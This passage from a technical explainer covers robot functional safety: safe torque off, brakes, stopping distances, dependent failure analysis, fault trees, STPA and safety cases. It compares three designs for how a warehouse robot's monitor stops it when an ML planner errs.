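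A transistor fault is very unlikely to restart the motor, because a random fault can't produce the complex switching pattern needed to keep it turning. Two simultaneous faults can still make the motor jerk by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs. For a motor with ten pole pairs and a 9:1 gearbox, that is up to 2 degrees at the joint, or about 3 cm at the end of an 80 cm arm.

Motors that run on plain direct current don't need a switching pattern to turn. DGUV warns that in an industrial drive for such a motor, the motor can turn even while STO is blocking the switching signals if two power components fail from a common cause. In categories 3 and 4, these drives need a second way to cut the power, such as a contactor.

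SEW-Eurodrive's *Characteristic safety values STO* rates one drive's STO at SIL 3 and PL e, with 2.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. That is 2.5% of what SIL 3 allows for a whole safety function. With single-pole wiring, the rating drops to SIL 2 and PL d. For one of its industrial drives, ABB reports similar failure rates, a response time of at most 5 milliseconds, and an ISO 13849 common-cause score of 80 out of 100.

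These ratings depend on testing, because one of the two shut-off paths can fail without anyone noticing. If a test would interrupt the machine's work, IEC 61800-5-2, the safety standard for drives, requires one test a year for PL d in category 3, one every three months for PL e in category 3, and one a day for PL e in category 4.

### Related functions in IEC 61800-5-2

| Function | What it does | What it has to measure |
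|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Prevents the motor from producing torque | Nothing |
| Safe brake control (SBC) | Cuts the current that holds a spring-loaded brake open | Nothing |
| Safe stop 1, timed (SS1-t) | Starts braking and triggers STO after a fixed time | Time |
| Safe stop 1, monitored (SS1-r) | Checks that the motor is slowing and triggers STO near standstill | Speed |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Brakes, then holds the motor still under power | Speed and position |
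| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Stops the motor if it exceeds a speed limit | Speed |
| Safely limited torque (SLT) | Does the same for torque | Torque, usually from the motor current |
| Safely limited position (SLP) | Does the same for position | Absolute position |

Some makers add a brake test, which DGUV does not list among the standard's functions.

Synapticon makes joint actuators for humanoids and robot dogs. Its *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)* describes a separate safety module between the drive's processor board and its power board. STO works purely in hardware. Neither STO nor SBC needs an encoder, the sensor that measures a shaft's rotation, but SS1-r, SS2 and SLS do. The module doesn't offer torque or position limits, but it sends safe position readings to an external safety controller, which could enforce a position limit. Synapticon's *FSoE* gives a shortest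 cycle of 6 milliseconds for these messages.

The simpler version of Synapticon's ACTILINK-JD actuator has only two safety functions, safe torque off (STO) and safe brake control (SBC). The fuller version has more, but *ACTILINK-JD Documentation* (2025) warns that the additional functions are switched off on delivery. If a technician replaces a failed joint and forgets to configure the new one, the robot may move normally without a safe speed limit.

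All the safety functions that monitor a motor's movement rely on the ordinary motor control and power transistors to brake it, and these parts also carry out the planner's commands. If these parts fail, the safety function can detect that the motor is not slowing down, but it can only trigger STO and let the motor coast. DGUV knew of no drive with a redundant power stage.

### A stopping distance for the warehouse robot

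Suppose the robot weighs 200 kg and is moving at 1.5 metres per second when its scanner detects a person. The scanner takes 80 milliseconds to respond, the safety controller 20 and the drives 10, so the robot travels for 110 milliseconds before it starts to slow down. The drives can slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. Without the drives, friction alone slows it at a tenth of that rate.

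Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

| Speed | Distance before slowing starts | Total if the drives brake | Total if the robot coasts | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 17 cm | 0.92 m | 7.7 m | 225 J |
| 0.75 m/s | 8 cm | 0.27 m | 2.0 m | 56 J |
| 0.3 m/s | 3 cm | 0.06 m | 0.33 m | 9 J |

A person walking towards the robot needs additional space, as in the calculation of the scanner's protective field.

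STO alone would let the robot roll almost 8 metres from full speed, so the designer would normally choose safe stop 1. The timed version is simpler but riskier. Braking from full speed takes one second, so the designer might set STO to act after 1.1 seconds. If a fault makes the drives accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared instead of braking, the robot could be moving at more than 3 metres per second when STO acts. The monitored version would detect the fault much sooner, but the robot would still coast after STO acts. A mechanical brake on the wheels could stop it without using the drives' power transistors.

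An emergency stop that disconnects the battery at once can also prevent the drives from braking. A braking motor generates energy that the battery normally absorbs. Without the battery, the energy flows into the drives' capacitors. If these total 2,000 microfarads, they can absorb only about 1.3 of the 225 joules before the voltage rises from 48 to 60 volts, the peak that Synapticon allows. A braking resistor can turn the rest into heat if the drives' control electronics still have power.

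### Raised arms and worn brakes

If the robot's arm is holding a box in the air, STO lets both fall unless a holding brake stops them. Springs press the brake closed and an electric current holds it open, so it closes when the power fails.

The brake should close before the motor loses torque. Synapticon's safety module closes the brake first and triggers STO after a set delay, but in the simpler version of the actuator, both happen at once. If the brake then takes 50 milliseconds to grip, a freely falling load drops about 1.2 cm and reaches half a metre per second, so the brake has to stop a moving load.

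Wear or leaking oil can weaken a brake without any visible sign. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) recommends an automatic brake test at least every eight hours or once per shift. If people regularly work underneath the load, DGUV recommends a redundant device to stop it from falling.

In the brake test, the motor pushes against the closed brake with 1.3 times the largest load torque, and the brake passes if the joint stays in place. Kollmorgen builds a test like this into some of its drives. But the test depends on the same drive that the brake is meant to back up. If a faulty current sensor makes the drive overestimate its torque by 30%, the motor applies only the largest load torque, and a brake with no margin left can pass.

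A brake that can hold a still load may take too long to stop a moving one, so DGUV also recommends measuring the stopping distance at least once a year. It prefers controlled stops, in which the motor slows the load and the brake closes only at standstill, because they cause less wear.

The planner's errors can also wear out the brake that protects people from them, even if the planner and brake share no electronics. DGUV's test rules for one type of emergency brake require a million operations under a static load but only 2,000 under a moving load. If planner errors cause one hard brake stop an hour, the robot reaches 2,000 stops in 83 days of continuous work.

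### Robots that fall when they lose torque

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting motor power can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Joint brakes may not help, because a robot with locked joints may topple at full length onto someone nearby, whereas one with limp joints tends to crumple where it stands.

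For a robot that would fall without torque, a controlled stop is better than immediate safe torque off (STO). The robot could step to a stable stance, kneel or sit, and trigger STO only when it can no longer fall. Until then, it depends on its balance software, inertial sensors, joint encoders, drives and battery. If the planner's computer also runs the balance software, a computer crash can disable both the planner and the controlled stop. STO would still remove the torque, but the robot would fall.

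Standards do not yet fully address this problem. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stay upright without power. ISO has a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that balance actively. Tech Briefs reported that Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said humanoids lacked even a basic emergency-stop button.

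### What the planner and the drives' safety functions still share

A drive often uses one encoder both to control the motor and to check that its speed is safe. If a fault makes the encoder report half the true speed and the planner commands 0.3 metres per second, the drive speeds up the wheel until the encoder reports 0.3. The wheel is then moving at 0.6, but a safety function with a limit of 0.5 detects no violation because it uses the same encoder reading.

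In many motors, a fault like this also disrupts the switching pattern, and the resulting loss of torque reveals the fault. But DGUV warns that modern motor control can run for a while without a working encoder, so the fault may not show at once. A broken encoder coupling is especially dangerous on a raised arm, because the encoder reading can stay unchanged while the arm falls.

Synapticon's listed versions with the full safety functions have a second encoder on the gearbox output. With a 9:1 gearbox, the motor should turn nine times for each turn of the output, so comparing the two encoders can reveal a fault. But both encoders are in the same housing, and Synapticon warns that magnetic fields above 5 millitesla can disturb them, so a magnetic gripper close to the joint might affect both.

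NORD, a drive maker, offers a safe speed limit and monitored stops without an encoder. This removes the shared encoder, but the drive presumably estimates speed from electrical measurements that the motor control may also use.

The brakes and the motors usually share a battery. If the battery fails while the robot is moving at full speed, the robot can lose its controlled stop just as the spring brakes close. Synapticon advises against closing its holding brakes at high speed because this can damage them. A single battery failure can therefore disable the controlled stop and damage the brakes.

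The STO wires may also run in the same cable as the network. Synapticon's joint actuators use one connector for both, which saves space in a robot's limbs. A cut cable is safe because the motor can produce torque only while both STO wires carry a voltage. If the cable is crushed and the two wires touch, either wire can keep both inputs on. The safety controller then has to detect the short circuit, for example with test pulses.

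Synapticon's drives also accept files over the network that carries the motion commands. New motor-control firmware can't override STO, but it can change how well the robot brakes. If an update reduces the deceleration from 1.5 to 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance from full speed grows from 0.92 to 1.29 metres, and the scanner's protective field may then be too short. DGUV requires the drive's settings and stopping behaviour to be tested again after any hardware or software change, including remote changes.

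### What triggers the stop

STO acts independently of the planner, but the decision to trigger it may not be independent. If the trigger comes from the planner's own cameras, the drive's SIL 3 rating does not protect a person the cameras miss. In the earlier example, even a perfect STO would prevent none of the 200 accidents per million hours, because the monitor missed the person and never triggered it.

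A laser scanner wired to the safe torque off (STO) inputs does not depend on the cameras, but it still has to detect people. Other triggers need no information about the surroundings.

| Trigger | What it measures | Harm it can limit | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Wheel or joint speed | The energy of an impact and the stopping distance | A slow collision, or crushing against a wall |
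| Force or torque limit | Motor current or a force sensor | How hard and how long the robot presses on someone | The first contact |
| Position limit | Joint angles | Injury in places the arm must never reach | Injury inside the permitted area, or when the base moves |
| Emergency stop button | A person's push | How long a dangerous motion continues | Harm that happens before someone reacts |

These triggers work even when the planner and every camera miss the person, and retraining the planner does not change their limits. But most allow some contact, so the designer has to show that the remaining harm is acceptable.

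Force limits work well only at low speed, because the force keeps rising while the robot reacts. Suppose a robot arm takes 20 milliseconds to respond after reaching its force limit, and the body part it touches resists with 25 newtons for every millimetre of compression. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm moves up to another 5 millimetres and adds up to 125 newtons, while at 1 metre per second it could add 500 newtons.

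The emergency stop depends on human reaction time. If a worker needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, a robot at full speed travels 2.25 metres before the command is sent. DGUV treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safety functions, not a substitute for them.

The designer can also make slow motion the default. The drives' safety functions would hold the warehouse robot to 0.3 metres per second unless the laser scanner signalled a clear path. A failed scanner or broken connection would leave the speed limit in force. The robot could still hit someone the scanner missed, so places where people often lean into the arm's path would need the lower limit all the time. At that speed, the robot has 9 joules of kinetic energy instead of 225, whether or not its cameras have detected anyone.

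## A dependent failure analysis of one robot in three designs

Engineers search for shared causes with a dependent failure analysis, which covers both common-cause and cascading failures. Its requirements are in Part 9 of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, but robot makers can use the same method. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot is choosing between three designs.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
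|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's sensor | The planner's cameras | The planner's cameras | A separate safety laser scanner |
| Monitor's computer | The planner's, under the same operating system | A separate virtual machine and the safety island on the planner's chip | A safety microcontroller |
| How it stops the robot | A command on the main network | Safe torque off (STO), triggered by the island | STO, wired to the microcontroller |

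### Listing what could defeat both systems

The first task is to list the pairs of elements assumed to be independent in the safety argument. In its safety manual for one microcontroller, Texas Instruments tells designers to consider both redundant parts and each function paired with the mechanism that protects it. A list limited to redundant parts would leave out the pair made up of the planner and the monitor.

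The engineers then look for causes that could make both elements of a pair fail. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 Dependent Failure Analysis using PSS*, call these root causes dependent failure initiators. For each initiator, the engineers identify the coupling factors that expose both elements to it and check that the safety measures prevent the failure or limit its effects.

Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Analysis Guidelines* give a procedure for this. Engineers apply a checklist of initiators to every element. They record the effect of each initiator that applies and the measure that prevents, detects or mitigates it, and they record why any others do not apply. The analysis ends when every initiator they have found has a sufficient measure. After a design change, they repeat the affected steps.

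The result of a dependent failure analysis depends on which initiators are on the checklist. Eclipse S-CORE lists software causes such as a shared operating system or data that one function sends to several others. For systems that need diverse development, it adds causes such as developers being the same people or having the same social and cultural background. It does not list glare or crouching workers, so a robot maker has to add them. The table applies six initiators to the three designs.

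| Initiator | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker crouches in dim light | Both systems may miss the worker | Both may miss the worker | The scanner detects anyone in its plane |
| Dirt covers a lens | Both lose part of the view | Both lose part of the view | The scanner does not use that lens |
| The operating system crashes | Both fail | The island can still stop the robot | The microcontroller can still stop the robot |
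| The planner overloads the memory | The stop comes late | A limit on memory traffic bounds the delay | The scanner's stop does not use that memory |
| The board's power supply fails | Both fail, and the drives need a timeout | The island fails too, and STO loses its enabling signal | The microcontroller has its own supply |
| The floor is wet | Both need more room to stop | Both need more room to stop | Both need more room to stop |

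Separate electronics do not protect the robot from a wet floor. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which a slippery road impairs both a car's steering and the braking meant to make it safe when the steering fails. If water halves the warehouse robot's deceleration, its stopping distance from full speed grows from 0.92 to 1.67 metres. The planner may brake too late, and the scanner's protective field may be too short. The designer can limit this risk by sizing the field for a wet floor or lowering the speed limit.

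A measure meant to detect a shared failure may be affected by the same failure. In design B, the island could compare the planner's distance to a worker with the monitor's, but a shifted camera would make both distances wrong by the same amount. ISO (2018) calls this a common mode failure, in which several elements fail in the same way. Its example is a pair of temperature sensors that trigger a safe state when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift together, the difference stays below the limit and they don't trigger the safe state.

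Engineers can test some of the measures by injecting faults. Jang and colleagues at Samsung and Cadence corrupted shared memory in a simulated chip while its processor cores changed speed, switched off or competed for the same data. They ran hundreds of combinations and recorded the longest recovery time. In one hazard they describe, a core locks a block of memory and then has a fault, which can leave other cores waiting indefinitely for the lock. The maker of design B could use such tests to check that the island still stops the robot in time.

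### How a fault tree exposes a shared element

A fault tree shows which combinations of events cause an accident. The engineer starts with the accident and works back through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. A simplified tree for design A, with a person already in the robot's path, looks like this:

- The robot hits the person (AND)
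  - The planner does not avoid the person (OR)
    - Dirt covers the lens
    - The operating system fails
    - The planner makes an error of its own
  - The monitor does not stop the robot (OR)
    - Dirt covers the lens
    - The operating system fails
    - The monitor has a fault of its own

The dirt and the operating system each appear under both branches. If L stands for the dirty lens, S for the operating system failure, and P and M for the separate faults of the planner and monitor, the tree simplifies to:

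(L or S or P) and (L or S or M) = L or S or (P and M)

These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that cause the accident. In design A, either L or S alone is enough to cause it. In design B, the operating system failure no longer disables the monitor, but L alone is still enough. In design C, L and S affect only the planner, so each combination must also include a fault in the scanner's channel.

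The simplification works only if both branches use the same name for the same event. Suppose each of the four events has a probability of one in 1,000. An engineer who lists "planner camera fault" and "monitor camera fault" separately, and does the same for the operating system, would calculate 0.003 × 0.003, or nine accidents in a million encounters. The correct figure is about 2,000 in a million, because either shared event alone can cause an accident.

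Fault trees don't represent partial dependence well. For example, dirt can hide a worker from the planner but leave enough detail for the monitor to detect the worker. Werling and colleagues, whose framework supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, note that an event in a fault tree either happens or doesn't. They therefore use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows connect conditions such as rain to everything they affect, with probabilities that depend on those conditions. For the warehouse robot, it is simpler to use the conditional miss probability.

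### Accident rates for the three designs

The accident rate is the planner's error rate times the conditional miss probability, plus the rate of computer faults that defeat both systems. All the inputs in this table are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that every such computer fault injures someone, which is pessimistic because the aisle will often be empty.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
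|---|---|---|---|
| Planner errors per hour (assumed) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Conditional miss probability (assumed) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Computer faults per hour that defeat both (assumed) | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Accidents per hour | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Average time between accidents in a fleet of 100 | 48 hours | 50 hours | 10,000 hours |

The hypervisor and safety island in design B prevent only about 5% of the accidents in design A. They remove the computer faults but leave the misread scenes, which are 20 times as frequent as those faults. Werling and colleagues say more generally that engineers can often remove the common causes of hardware and software faults but can only reduce those of performance limits, for example by using different kinds of sensor.

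Even with design C, a fleet of 100 robots running day and night would have an accident about every 14 months. This rate leaves out hardware faults in the scanner's channel, which could fail dangerously once per million hours if it only just met SIL 2. Each fault might stay hidden until the planner's next error, so it could cause one accident before anyone repaired it. These accidents would roughly double the total rate for design C but barely change the rates for designs A and B.

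### Changing the assumptions

Isolating the computer always saves the same 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, so its relative value depends on how many people the monitor misses.

| Conditional miss probability | Accidents per hour without isolation | With isolation | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% |
| 0.05 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% |
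| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 91% |

Computer faults cause most of the accidents only when the conditional miss probability is below 0.01. The last row also describes a robot that has a separate scanner but evaluates it on the planner's computer. Adding the scanner to design A would cut accidents about 19-fold, and then evaluating it on a separate computer would cut them another 11-fold. With these inputs, a maker that can afford only one change should add the scanner.

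The threshold of 0.01 is the rate of shared computer faults divided by the rate of planner errors. If the planner made only one error in 10,000 hours, the threshold would rise to 0.1, and isolation would prevent a third of the accidents in design A. If only one in ten computer faults injured someone, the threshold would fall to 0.001.

Design C depends most on the 0.001 assumed for the scanner. In the earlier example of workers who lean over pallets, the scanner missed about 9% of the people whom the planner had endangered. With that figure, design C would have 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, less than half the rate of design B but 89 times the rate calculated with 0.001. Even if the scanner never missed anyone in its plane, it would achieve 0.001 only if no more than one in 1,000 planner errors involved someone outside that plane. The maker would probably need another sensor to cover the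 space above the pallets, or a low speed limit wherever people lean in.

### Which inputs a maker can measure

| Input | What a maker can measure today | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Planner errors, 10⁻³ per hour | Ten errors in 10,000 hours would put the rate between 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000 hours | Errors nobody noticed, and the next version's rate |
| Miss probability with shared cameras, 0.2 | Ten misses in 50 planner errors would put it between 10% and 34% | Its value at other sites |
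| Miss probability with the scanner, 0.001 | The scanner's detection capability within its plane | How often planner errors involve people outside the plane |
| Shared computer faults, 10⁻⁵ per hour | Crashes in fleet logs, and the effects of injected faults | The rate of rare software faults |
| No shared computer faults in B or C | The effect of each fault that testers inject | Faults nobody thought to inject |

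The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A fleet of 100 robots would accumulate 50,000 hours and about 50 planner errors in three weeks. Fifty errors are enough to show whether the conditional miss probability with shared cameras is nearer 0.2 or 0.01, and therefore whether isolating the computer should be the priority. Supervisors would have to prevent injuries during the trial, and engineers could replay the recorded scenes through the monitor afterwards.

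The scanner's 0.001 is much harder to confirm. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), so that a perfect test does not produce an estimate of zero. A thousand planner errors without a miss by the scanner would give 1/1,002, or about 0.001. At the assumed error rate, observing that many errors would take a million hours of operation.

In an illustrative example, Werling and colleagues test three sensors in 1,000 encounters, with zero, one and two misses. If the sensors err independently, a two-of-three vote fails with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If a shared cause also made two of them miss together once in 10,000 encounters, the vote would fail about ten times as often, but the test would have a 90% chance of never encountering that cause.

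Tests that change one condition at a time can also miss failures that occur only when conditions combine. Werling and colleagues give an example with simulated data in which the angle of another car affects detection only when the test car is moving fast. Changing one condition at a time from the same slow baseline did not reveal this in 100 runs, but testing combinations did in 96. A robot maker could similarly find that a monitor detects crouching workers in good light and standing workers in dim light, but misses workers who crouch in dim light.

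According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), even a large test gives only an approximate failure rate, because the measured rate depends on how often each kind of scene occurs in the test, and nobody knows exactly how often each will occur in operation. The German car industry association (VDA, 2025) says that engineers usually cannot obtain reliable statistics for software faults, so it mainly recommends fault trees without probabilities. The zeros for designs B and C are therefore the least reliable inputs. An error of 10⁻⁶ in either zero would hardly change the result for design B but would double it for design C.

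Guesses about dependence can also be too favourable, as the field data from Hauge and colleagues showed.

### STPA on a mobile robot

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of shared parts. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw the control structure, which shows what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. For each command, they look for situations where giving it, omitting it, mistiming it or applying it for too long would be hazardous. Finally, they work out why a controller might do any of these things in those situations.

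*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a warehouse robot at Amazon Robotics that moves at up to 2 metres per second. A neural network combines data from the robot's lidar and depth camera. The analysis identifies nine unsafe control actions, including not commanding a stop when a person is within braking distance.

In several of Negri's scenarios, no component fails. The network may not recognise workers in yellow vests because it was not adequately trained to. A change in lighting may gradually reduce its accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7%. If 50 robots operate where the designers planned for 20, delays may grow from 22 to 180 milliseconds, so a robot at full speed travels another 32 centimetres during the delay.

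A dependent failure analysis could find the same causes, but only if its checklist included vests, lighting and fleet size. STPA leads engineers to them more directly, because they start with a missing or late stop and look for anything that could explain it. In design B, for example, they would find that the monitor did not command a stop because it wrongly classified the aisle as empty, and would trace that error to the same camera images that caused the planner's error. STPA does not estimate how often this happens, so the maker still needs the conditional miss probability to compare designs.

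Negri proposes a supervisor that detects unusual inputs, gradual loss of accuracy, delays and sensor faults, and then slows or stops the robot. It does not appear to have its own person detector. The robot's existing perception system must still detect at least 98% of hazards, which would allow 1,000 misses in 50,000 test scenarios. If the supervisor does not recognise yellow vests as unusual, it might not intervene.

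The supervisor also has up to two seconds after detecting a problem to slow the robot to half a metre per second. A robot at full speed could travel almost 4 metres in that time, so the existing proximity check would still have to protect anyone nearby. Negri presents the design as work in progress, with simulation under way and no field trials yet.

### The claim of independence in a safety case

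A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for systems with machine learning, including one for a learned sensor and the guards that monitor it. They use conventional software for the guards because the argument requires more confidence in the guards than in the sensor.

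The template requires an analysis of whether the sensor and guard are separate enough to avoid common-cause failures, and gives reliance on a similar input data stream as an example of a problem. It also lists possible "defeaters", reasons why a claim may be wrong. One is that the sensor and guard lack diversity, perhaps because they find the same situations difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest three responses:

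- Give the guard a different type of input data, as design C does with its scanner.
- Run the guard on a different computer, as design C does. The island in design B provides part of this separation.
- Justify a certain level of dependence and take it into account when evaluating confidence in the system.

The maker of design B cannot claim that the planner and monitor use separate data, so it would have to justify the dependence. With a conditional miss probability of 0.2, it would have to argue that one accident per 5,000 hours is acceptable. More evidence about the hypervisor would not help, because the accidents come from the shared images.

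The maker of design C can show from a wiring diagram that the scanner and cameras are separate. It is harder to support the claim that the scanner catches 99.9% of the planner's errors, and the maker would have to do so again each time the planner is retrained.
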